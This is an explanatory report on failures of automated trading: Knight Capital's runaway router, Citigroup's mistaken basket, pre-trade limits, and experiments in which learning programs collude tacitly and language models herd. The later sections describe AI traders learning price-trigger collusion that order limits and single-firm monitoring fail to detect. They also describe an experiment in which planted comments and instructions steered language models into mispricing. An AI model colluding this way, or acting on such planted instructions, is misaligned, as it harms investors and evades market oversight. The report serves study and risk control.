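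Suppose a trader deposits $120,000 to hold ten bitcoin priced at $120,000 each, a position worth ten times the deposit. If the price falls 10%, to $108,000, the deposit is gone. The exchange's software therefore starts to sell the position shortly before that point, without human approval. Its sales push the price down, which can trigger automatic sales of other traders' positions, as with the stop orders of 2010, but here no Stop Logic interrupts the chain across the market.

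Sometimes the software cannot sell fast enough. If the best buyers offer only $104,000 per bitcoin, selling ten bitcoin leaves a gap of $40,000 that the trader's deposit does not cover. The exchange's insurance fund pays for such gaps. If the fund is too small, many exchanges use auto-deleveraging. The software picks traders on the winning side, usually those with the largest profits and the most borrowing, and closes their positions against the losing ones.

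In the example, it might choose a trader who had bet on a fall in the price of ten bitcoin and close both positions at $108,000. That trader keeps the profit made down to that price but gives up the last $40,000, and the exchange stays solvent.

That outcome is worse if the winner is a market maker, which may have held the bet only to offset ten bitcoin it owned on another exchange. Without the bet, it loses $10,000 for every further $1,000 fall in the price. It has to sell its bitcoin or find new protection in a collapsing market, and other market makers, who can expect the same treatment, have a reason to stop quoting. Auto-deleveraging protects the exchange much as a withdrawal rule protects a trading firm, and it can harm the market in the same way.

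On Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange, liquidations came to about $10 billion, and auto-deleveraging closed winning positions. Defenders of auto-deleveraging argue that the exchange would otherwise have become insolvent and been unable to pay any of its winners. This is a fair argument for keeping auto-deleveraging as a last resort, but it does not justify relying on it before anything has slowed the selling.

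A halt across all crypto exchanges would be hard to arrange because they operate around the clock in many countries, under no single regulator. If one exchange halts alone, its customers cannot trade there while prices move elsewhere, and the loans behind their positions can turn bad during the pause. US share trading avoids the first of these problems because all the exchanges must halt together.

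Binance also had a fault in how it valued collateral. Traders could use USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar, as collateral, and Binance valued it at the price on its own exchange. That price fell to about 65 cents while the token stayed close to a dollar elsewhere, so the software liquidated traders whose collateral was sound. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation to holders of USDe and two other tokens. It also changed its price calculation to include the price at which issuers would redeem the tokens, and set a minimum price for USDe in that calculation.

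These changes correct the prices the software acts on, but each exchange still liquidates at its own speed, with no agreed point at which all the exchanges stop.

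## Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

A trading halt takes effect only after orders have moved prices. A firm can stop its own mistakes earlier, with pre-trade controls. Knight Capital, a large American broker and market maker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it had no adequate check at the last point before its orders left the firm. Citigroup's London business had several checks in 2022, which blocked more than half of a mistaken $444 billion sale but let the rest through to a trading algorithm.

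### Old code on one server

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its routers, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure began with router code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

The old code, called Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each customer order and stopped the router once the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier step in the router's program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete.

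In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated the old function. The flag would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server with the old code.

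Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the incident. Installing the code in stages gave little protection, because the exchange's program had not started and the flag was not yet in normal use.

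The first warnings came at 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, when orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to start sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The firm therefore had 89 minutes to fix the fault before the disastrous trading began.

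### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent small orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's systems detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades to fill 212 customer orders, or roughly 19,000 trades for each. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It was also short $3.15 billion of shares in another 74 companies, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and had to buy them back. Knight's own trading helped push prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved more than 10%.

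The loss works out as:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes = about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second

This is an average, since the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm. Its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

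When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in the "33 Account". This account collected positions from several sources, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing position was coming from. Their monitoring screen was little help because it produced no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

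The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. All eight servers then had the old code, but orders were still arriving with the flag, so Power Peg started on those seven too. The rollback would have been safe only if staff had also stopped the flagged orders.

Staff could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that they needed clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

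An automatic limit could have acted much sooner. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the 33 Account's gross position, which adds purchases and short sales together, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

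Other common limits would have been less useful. The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would not have stopped the trading. A limit on the net position, which subtracts short sales from purchases, would have counted only $350 million of the $6.65 billion. Knight had a cap on prices, 9.5% from the best available quote, but it did not apply to orders for the exchange's opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 orders.

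### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010 to prevent this kind of failure. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. One of its targets was "naked access", in which a broker let customers trade under its name without checking their orders first. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which explains the rule, cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of US share trading.

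Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject several kinds of order before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a total credit or capital limit set beforehand
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders that would break trading rules, or that involve securities the customer or broker may not trade

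The broker must also restrict its trading systems to people it has authorised, and send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

The broker must keep the financial limits under its own "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen them to trade faster. The broker can assign some of the regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to perform them, but remains responsible for the result.

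The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed" but does not prescribe any figures, and the SEC expects a broker for small investors to choose different limits from one that serves high-speed traders. This flexibility is useful, but it means a firm can have many controls and still lack the one it needs. The SEC found failings at Knight under most parts of the rule.

| Requirement | What the SEC found at Knight |
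|---|---|
| Block orders beyond a total capital limit | Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block orders automatically |
| Block erroneous and duplicate orders | Checks existed earlier in the process, but Knight had no adequate check on orders leaving the router |
| Manage the other risks of market access | Knight had no written procedure for installing code in the router, and no guidance for responding to incidents |
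| Keep a written description of the controls | The description was still incomplete, and partly wrong, a year after the rule took effect |
| Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance | The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight had also missed a chance to learn from a smaller accident. In October 2011, one of its market-making desks used data from a weekend test to produce live quotes on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

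Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the firm's trading losses, so the risk of such losses was a stronger reason to have better controls than fear of the regulator.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field. Each unit of the share index was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

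Two faults made the mistake harder to spot. A tool traders could use to build such baskets was not working that morning. The order-entry screen was also not receiving prices, and used −1 as the price of the index. The field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right, although other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were for soft blocks, which a trader can override. The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without reading the whole list. A second window then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

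| Stage | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop the largest orders | 291 | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejects orders with missing data or for closed markets | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend orders after selling has begun | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled the basket, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

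The loss was limited partly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads its sales over the rest of the day. This left time for people to step in, but the staff responsible for monitoring did not. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave. A desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds and did not pass them on. While prices fell, staff on that desk answered clients' questions and searched the news for a cause, without realising that Citigroup's own order was responsible.

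The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, describes a similar failure in a second team. The team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by chance at 9:07, while checking a colleague's work. A risk screen showed a negative position of $800 million, growing quickly, when it should have shown a positive one of about $1.1 billion. It took several attempts to cancel the basket, and the last orders stopped at 9:10:30. Noticing the mistake had taken about 11 minutes, and finding and cancelling the order took more than three.

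The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling early.

### Hard blocks and warnings

The order-entry system's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the mistaken orders, and its warnings stopped none. The warnings all went to the same person, who already believed the order was correct.

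The warnings were also badly designed. Citigroup's system put all its warnings in one list and let traders dismiss all the soft ones with one click. The most important warning, about the value of the whole basket, was at the bottom and gave no figure because the system lacked the prices to calculate one.

Traders had probably learned to ignore the warnings because they appeared so often. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk explained that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data or price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that year that nobody in the region was monitoring whether traders overrode these warnings appropriately. Traders who can move a whole market with one click are subject to the same approval fatigue as people who supervise AI agents.

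Warnings are still useful. Citigroup's soft limits were $50 million for a single order and $100 million for a basket. Legitimate trades can exceed these amounts, so a hard block at that level would stop real business. But the hard limit for a single order was $2 billion, 40 times the soft limit, and catching a mistaken order between the two depended on the trader's attention. A firm could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve very large baskets, or by making the trader retype the basket's total value.

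Citigroup had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket in London, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. The New York limit, $4 billion at the time of the incident, would have stopped the entire basket. A rule blocking orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume would also have stopped it. Citigroup already applied this rule to orders sent directly to an exchange, but not to orders that passed through its algorithms first.

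Within two weeks of the incident, the bank introduced both limits in London and cut the hard limit for one order from $2 billion to $250 million. The new basket limit is also $4 billion, about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A smaller typing error could still get past it, so the other limits and the design of the warnings still matter.

A hard block can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup staff switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. That May, a client's order made the system send about 600 orders a second to an exchange. The exchange spotted the problem at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup stopped it by 2:45, after the system had sent more than a million orders. The bank's own monitoring had raised no alarm because its alarms depended on the disabled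 check.

### Layered limits on a runaway program

The SEC's explanation of the Market Access Rule gives the example of a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, or $6,000 an order. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Suppose the firm applies four pre-trade controls, and the program has no position when the fault begins:

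- **Order size:** reject any order for more than 1,000 shares.
- **Price collar:** reject any order priced more than 5% away from the current market price.
- **Message rate:** block the program once it has sent 600 orders within one second.
- **Total exposure:** reject any order that would take the value of its shares and open orders above $10 million.

The program only buys, and every accepted order is filled. The firm later sells the shares at a 7% loss, about the same percentage that Knight lost on its unwanted positions.

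| Fault | Limit that trips first | Most it can buy | Loss at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order for 300,000 shares instead of 300 | Order size, at once | Nothing | None |
| One order at $200 instead of $20 | Price collar, at once | Nothing | None |
| 1,000 normal-looking orders a second | Message rate, after 0.6 seconds | $3.6 million | $252,000 |
| 100 normal-looking orders a second | Total exposure, after about 17 seconds | $10 million | $700,000 |

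In the SEC's example, the message rate limit is reached first, and the loss is $252,000 instead of the $50.4 million that two minutes of trading would cost. The slower program loses more than the fast one because it never reaches the rate limit and continues until it has used up the exposure limit. The largest possible loss is $10 million, if the shares become worthless. A program that sells short has no maximum loss, because the price of buying the shares back can keep rising.

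If the rate limit only slows the program to 600 orders a second instead of blocking it, the program reaches the exposure limit in about two and a half seconds. The price collar gives little protection when the program's own purchases push the price up gradually, because the collar moves with the market.

The exposure limit must also count orders when the program sends them, as the SEC requires. Suppose it counted only completed trades, and reports of them arrived half a second late. If the rate limit failed, the fast program could send another 500 orders before the total caught up, and would buy $13 million of shares instead of $10 million.

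### Kill switches

A kill switch is useful when the limits don't cover a problem. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, recommends that firms build one into their trading software, if possible with separate controls for each system. Both the trader and the person responsible for risk should be able to use it. Some kill switches still allow orders that reduce the firm's risk, such as sales of shares it already holds.

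FIA calls the kill switch a last resort and suggests it may be redundant if traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate limits. That condition is hard to verify. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded they satisfied the Market Access Rule. A kill switch can stop a system even when nobody knows which limit is missing.

A kill switch still depends on someone deciding to use it. Disconnecting a large broker by mistake stops its customers from trading, so staff have good reason to look for another explanation first. A firm can make the decision easier by setting a rule in advance. Knight, for example, could have told its staff to disconnect the router whenever unmatched trades exceeded $20 million, and to investigate afterwards.

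Software could also apply such a rule itself. In WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?*, a former high-frequency trader named Lauer argues that people cannot monitor these systems and that computers should do it. Knight already had a system that automatically stopped some of one trading group's strategies when their losses passed a limit, but it had nothing similar for the router.

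### When tight limits do harm

A limit that suits a quiet day can stop a healthy market maker when other people most need it to trade, as happened to many firms in the flash crash of 2010. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, which is the ability to buy or sell quickly without moving the price much.

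Suppose the market maker in the example already holds $3 million of shares when investors want to sell it another $12 million. It can buy $7 million before it reaches its $10 million limit, so the investors must sell the other $5 million to someone else, probably at a lower price. Doubling the limit to $20 million would let the market maker buy everything, but it would also double what a runaway program could buy. The firm can at least design the limit to block only further purchases, so that the market maker can still sell.

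Trading firms raised a version of this objection before the SEC adopted its rule. They said that some programs cancel most of their orders before they are filled, so counting every open order in full would greatly overstate the risk and force firms to quote less. The SEC let firms count only part of an open order's value if a tested model of how often their orders are filled supported the lower figure. However, a faulty program's orders may be filled far more often than the model predicts.

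Splitting a limit across exchanges can also leave part of it unusable. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a $1 million limit who trades on five exchanges. If the broker sets a fixed limit of $200,000 for each exchange, the customer cannot move unused capacity between them, and can use only a fifth of the total when trading on just one.

Citigroup faced this trade-off in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile. One of its controls suspended an order if the share's price had moved 5% since the order arrived. The bank raised the threshold to 15%, which was a reasonable way to keep trading, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. The threshold was still 15% on the day of the mistaken basket, and the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more and reduced the sales. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four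 days after the mistaken basket.

An expiry date would have prevented this. The *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, tells firms to make sure that temporary changes to credit and capital limits revert to their earlier values. Firms also need to decide who can make the changes. At Citigroup, traders altered the maximum size in one quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the bank's policy required. Of these changes, 31 raised the limit. In 2025, the FCA found unclear ownership of trade controls at other firms, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

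The conflict is much weaker for limits on quantities that should stay small even in a volatile market. A market maker may have good reason to hold more shares during a crash, but a router should never buy 100,000 shares for a customer who ordered 100. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, and blocked the excess, without trading less on a busy day.

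## Experiments with trading programs that learn

A firm can set limits most easily when it can predict what its program will do, as it can if the program follows a formula. Prediction is harder if the program learns by trial and error. In experiments, such programs have come to trade less competitively without anyone telling them to.

### A market maker that follows a formula

In 2008 Avellaneda and Stoikov published a quoting model that became the foundation of modern market-making models, according to *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019). The market maker first calculates a reservation price, *r*, which is what one more unit of the security is worth to it, given what it already holds:

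*r* = *s* − *q*γσ²(*T* − *t*)

It then places its bid and ask at equal distances on either side of *r*. The total spread between them is:

γσ²(*T* − *t*) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/*k*)

The symbols mean:

- *s*: the mid price, halfway between the market's best bid and best ask
- *q*: the market maker's inventory in units, which is negative if it has sold units it does not own
- γ: its risk aversion, or how much profit it will give up to reduce risk
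- σ: the volatility of the price, or how much it typically moves in one session
- *T* − *t*: the time left in the session, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end
- *k*: how quickly the chance of a trade falls as a quote moves away from the mid price
- ln: the natural logarithm

Suppose the mid price is 100 and the market maker holds five units at the start of the session, with γ = 0.1, σ = 2 and *k* = 1.5.

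*r* = 100 − 5 × 0.1 × 2² × 1 = 98

Spread = 0.1 × 2² × 1 + (2/0.1) × ln(1 + 0.1/1.5) = 0.40 + 1.29 = 1.69

The market maker therefore bids about 97.15 and asks 98.85. With no inventory, it would bid 99.15 and ask 100.85. The lower prices attract buyers and put off sellers, which reduces the inventory. In the model, the chance of a trade falls exponentially with the distance from the mid price, so these quotes make a sale about 400 times as likely as a purchase.

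The adjustment for inventory shrinks as the session goes on, because the price has less time to move against the market maker. At the end, *r* equals the mid price and the spread is 1.29, whatever the inventory.

The model ignores fees, order sizes, minimum price steps and the queue of orders at each price, so a firm has to adapt it before using it. But a reviewer can check with a calculator, before the program runs, how far its quotes can be from the mid price. If the firm caps the inventory at ten units in either direction and keeps the other values the same, *r* is never more than 4 from the mid price, and no quote is more than 4.85 from it.

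### What learning replaces

With reinforcement learning, the method also used for the simulated network defenders, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, instead of using the formula. The designer still chooses the program's inputs, its possible actions and the reward, which might be profit minus a penalty for a large inventory. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to assume how prices move or how often customers trade.

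The experiments below mostly use Q-learning, a simple version. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. After each action, it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + discounted value of the best next action)

The number α sets how much weight the latest result gets. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random in case it turns out to be better. These random trials become rarer over time.

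A firm can still cap the size and price of each order, because the designer chooses the list of actions. It is much harder to predict which sequence of permitted orders the program will settle on, because that depends on the results it happened to get in training and on how other traders responded. No equation gives the worst case. If the program keeps learning after launch, it can also drift from the version the firm tested.

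### Traders that learn to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether learning programs would collude without communicating. They simulated a market in which a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, goes on sale in each period. It has four kinds of participant:

- **Informed traders**, usually two, know what the asset will be worth and choose how much to buy or sell. Q-learning programs play this role.
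- **Noise traders** buy and sell at random.
- **Investors who ignore news** buy more when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above.
- **A market maker** sees the total of the informed and random orders, but not who sent them. It sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the risk of mispricing the asset.

An informed trader's order moves the price against it, so two informed traders earn more if both limit their orders. Suppose an asset is worth £12 more than usual, and every 100 shares the two traders buy raise the price by £1.

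| Trader A buys | Trader B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | £8 | £1,600 | £1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | £6 | £1,800 | £1,800 |
| 400 | 300 | £7 | £2,000 | £1,500 |

If both informed traders buy 400 shares, neither can gain by changing its order alone, so this is the competitive outcome. In a cartel, each would buy 300. But each would then be tempted to buy 400 while the other bought 300, so something has to keep them both at 300. When both buy 300, the sellers get £2 a share less, and the price reflects less of what the traders know.

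Dou and colleagues gave each program three inputs: the previous price, the previous asset's true value and the current asset's value. With 15 possible order sizes, each table had 46,500 entries. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and ended each run once the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods.

With little noise and many investors who ignored news, the programs captured about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. That extra profit is small, however. In the table, for example, a cartel earns only 12.5% more than traders who compete. The programs' profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

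The programs learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy, holding back after a moderate price move and trading aggressively after a large one. An aggressive order by either program causes a large price move, so both trade aggressively in the next period and lose money. The programs learn this strategy without reasoning about punishment. Early in training, large orders look best because the other program is still acting at random. Once both place large orders constantly, profits fall, and so does the estimated value of large orders. Small orders then look better after a moderate price move. When both programs choose them, the price moves moderately again, which reinforces the habit.

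Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding an unexpected order to the market. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's average trade had no effect. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to roughly the same burst of aggressive trading in the next period, as expected if the programs were reacting to a threshold. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs. The programs could then no longer detect each other's large orders, and the extra profit disappeared.

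When there was a lot of noise, or few investors who ignored news, the price revealed too little for this strategy to work. The programs still made profits above the competitive level, but this time because of an error in learning. Suppose a large order is equally likely to earn £300 or lose £100, so it earns £100 on average, while a small order always earns £90. The program starts with correct estimates, has a learning rate α of 0.1, and considers only the current period.

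If the large order loses, its estimate falls to 0.9 × £100 + 0.1 × (−£100) = £80. The program then switches to small orders, so it gets no new results to correct the mistake unless a random trial pays off. If the large order wins, its estimate rises to £120, and the program keeps placing large orders, whose results correct the estimate. Mistakes that make large orders look bad therefore last longer than mistakes that make them look good.

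A program loses money if it alone makes this mistake, but when all the programs make it, they all trade cautiously and benefit. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". When they forced one program to place a larger order, the other did not react, which confirmed that no punishment was involved.

The conditions that weaken collusion depend on which mechanism is at work:

| Change | Price-trigger collusion | Collusion through the learning error |
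|---|---|---|
| More informed traders | Weaker, from four traders upwards | Weaker |
| More noise | Weaker | Stronger |
| Less weight on future profits | Weaker | Little effect |

Collusion was therefore weakest at intermediate levels of noise, but average profits stayed above the competitive level throughout the range. No single remedy works for both mechanisms. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the programs' memory could prevent the price-trigger strategy but worsen the learning error.

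### Market makers that learn to charge more

In that experiment, the market maker followed a pricing rule and its customers were programs that learned. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) instead had Q-learning programs compete as market makers, setting prices for a risky asset.

Some of the market-making programs' customers have better information about what the asset is worth. A market maker therefore tends to sell just before good news and buy just before bad news, a problem called adverse selection. The programs learned to limit this problem by adjusting their prices, as economic theory predicts.

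Theory also predicts that competing market makers will undercut one another until the spread covers only their costs, but the programs stopped short of this and kept a markup. An earlier version of the study by Colliard and colleagues found that the markup fell as the number of market makers rose, much as collusion weakened with more traders in the other experiment.

The markup was larger when the programs received noisier feedback about how profitable each price was. Suppose cutting the price by a penny would raise a market maker's average profit from £50 to £55 a day, but its profit typically varies by £500 from day to day. The market maker would need about 80,000 days at each price to be reasonably sure that the lower one was better. If profits varied by only £50, about 800 days would be enough. Until a program has enough results, it can easily settle on a price that is too high.

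As a result, the programs' markups were larger when no customer had inside knowledge, even though market makers face less risk in that case and should charge less. Their spreads also responded more to an increase in adverse selection than to a decrease, so customers would pay more when the risk rose but would not get the full benefit when it fell.

Dou and colleagues point out that these market makers did not take past prices into account. They therefore could not have punished a rival for undercutting them, so their markup is closer to the result of the learning error than to that of the price-trigger strategy.

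### Herding among language models

Traders herd when they make the same trades at the same time. Language models might herd because many firms use the same few models, which learn from similar data.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what remained. The more capable two models were on general tests, the more similar the remaining parts of their decisions were. Having the same developer had no significant effect on this similarity.

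The overlap matters because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, while shared ones do not. If *V* is the variance of one model's remaining decisions, *N* the number of models and ρ the average correlation between them, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ)*V*/*N* + ρ*V*

Ross and colleagues estimated *V* at 0.021 and the last term, which does not shrink as models are added, at 0.010. For ten independent models the variance would be 0.0021, but with the measured overlap it is about 0.011, more than five times as much.

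The link with capability is less certain than it appears from the study's statistics, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could affect many of the results.

The researchers then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside random traders for 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely, so the models' agreement with one another did not make the price less accurate.

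In another version, every model received eight comments in each round, all saying that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

The comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, and all the language models in each market were copies of one model. The experiment therefore shows how much damage a shared false belief can do, but gives little evidence about how often different firms' models would come to share one.

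Contests with real money suggest that AI models may trade quite differently from one another. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, in which eight leading models each received $10,000 per contest to trade American technology shares for two weeks. Given the same instructions, one model made 158 trades and another made 1,418. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones. Only six of the 32 results were profitable. However, models that usually trade differently could still all sell on the same alarming news, and a few two-week contests are unlikely to include a crash that would test this.

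Language models also behave differently from programs that learn by trial and error. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had both kinds decide whether to withdraw money from an investment fund. The trial-and-error programs, which used Q-learning, all withdrew, even when the fund was sound. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which one bad experience puts a learner off an action for good. The resulting run on the fund left the programs worse off, although a similar bias had produced extra profits in the trading experiment.

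The language models never withdrew from a sound fund. When a fund's condition is middling, economic theory allows for either everyone staying or everyone leaving. In that range, the models made different choices because their predictions of what the others would do differed.

### Project Logos

Central banks are building their own test of herding. In *Project Logos* (2026), the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is working with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Deutsche Bundesbank. Language models will manage portfolios in a simulated market, alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will study how the models interpret information, divide up their money and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS project poster, they also aim to see whether stress amplifies the effects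 and to try out ways of changing the agents' behaviour.

The project was still under way in June 2026, and its partners had published a design but no findings on herding. The comparison with rule-based managers should be useful, because Ross and colleagues compared language models only with random traders. Existing programs can herd too, as stock market programs did when they stopped trading during the flash crash of 2010, so the important question is whether language models make the problem worse.

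Even clear results would have a limited scope, because portfolio managers decide how much to hold of each asset, which is a much slower task than quoting prices. A simulation also reflects its designers' assumptions about what news the agents receive and how much their trades move prices.

### What trading firms use now

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that sets standards for trading between large institutions, asked its members how they use AI. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026) reports that AI most often supplies one input to a larger system, such as a forecast of prices or trading volume. Some firms also use it to split up large orders or choose an exchange. The members knew of no fully autonomous trading systems and no generative AI that traded directly.

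In one of FMSB's illustrative cases, a currency dealer uses language models to turn news and analysts' reports into trading signals. The models are too slow to set prices, so several steps separate them from the market. A reinforcement learning program adjusts the prices offered to clients and decides how to carry out trades. Before any order leaves the firm, separate controls check its size, price and the resulting position. These controls do not use AI, so a mistake by the learning program cannot loosen them.

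The review is based on discussions and does not say how many firms use each method. Its participants also have an interest in showing that existing controls are adequate. In a Bank of England speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) likewise says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The speech cites FMSB for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

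Later reports suggest the same. In July 2026, Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's AI agents outperform 60/40 portfolio in historical backtests* described a test in which JPMorgan's agents divided money between shares and bonds using two decades of past data. The best agent beat a standard portfolio by 0.7 percentage points a year, but the bank's strategists were "wary of handing off" such decisions. In November, traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep people in the job for a while.

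### Simple markets and simple learners

An obvious objection to the collusion experiments is that their conditions are very different from those on a trading desk. Two programs trade with each other under rules that never change, and no new competitor arrives. The runs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which at one trade a second, around the clock, would take between about eight months and nearly 1,600 years.

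Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets, where billions of trades are feasible. This answers the objection about time, but the programs in the experiment learned by trading against each other, and programs that two firms train separately do not. They would have to learn the price-trigger strategy from simulated rivals, and it might not work against a real one. The learning error is more likely to carry over to real markets, because each program can develop it alone.

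The traders colluded across a range of learning rates, and also when the market maker was a Q-learning program. Giving the traders more inputs, such as a longer price history, strengthened the price-trigger strategy, which suggests that more sophisticated programs would not necessarily be safer.

But these checks all used the same family of learning methods. In the fund experiment, two kinds of AI faced the same decision and behaved very differently, so we cannot assume that a result from Q-learning holds for neural networks or language models. The collusion experiments are good evidence that programs can reach a collusive outcome without instructions, and that several fairly ordinary conditions produce it. They do not measure how common it is in real markets or how much it costs investors.

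### Why limits on orders miss collusion and herding

Pre-trade controls block orders that are too large, but colluding traders place smaller orders than competing traders would. In the example with two traders, a limit of 500 shares lets through both the competitive order of 400 and the collusive order of 300. A limit of 350 would block only the competitive order.

A single firm also cannot detect collusion by examining its own trades, because an order for 300 shares might reflect caution, a lack of money or doubts about the asset's value. Somebody would need to see all the traders' orders and estimate what they would have done in competition. A regulator could look for bursts of aggressive trading after large price moves, but the learning error does not produce this pattern.

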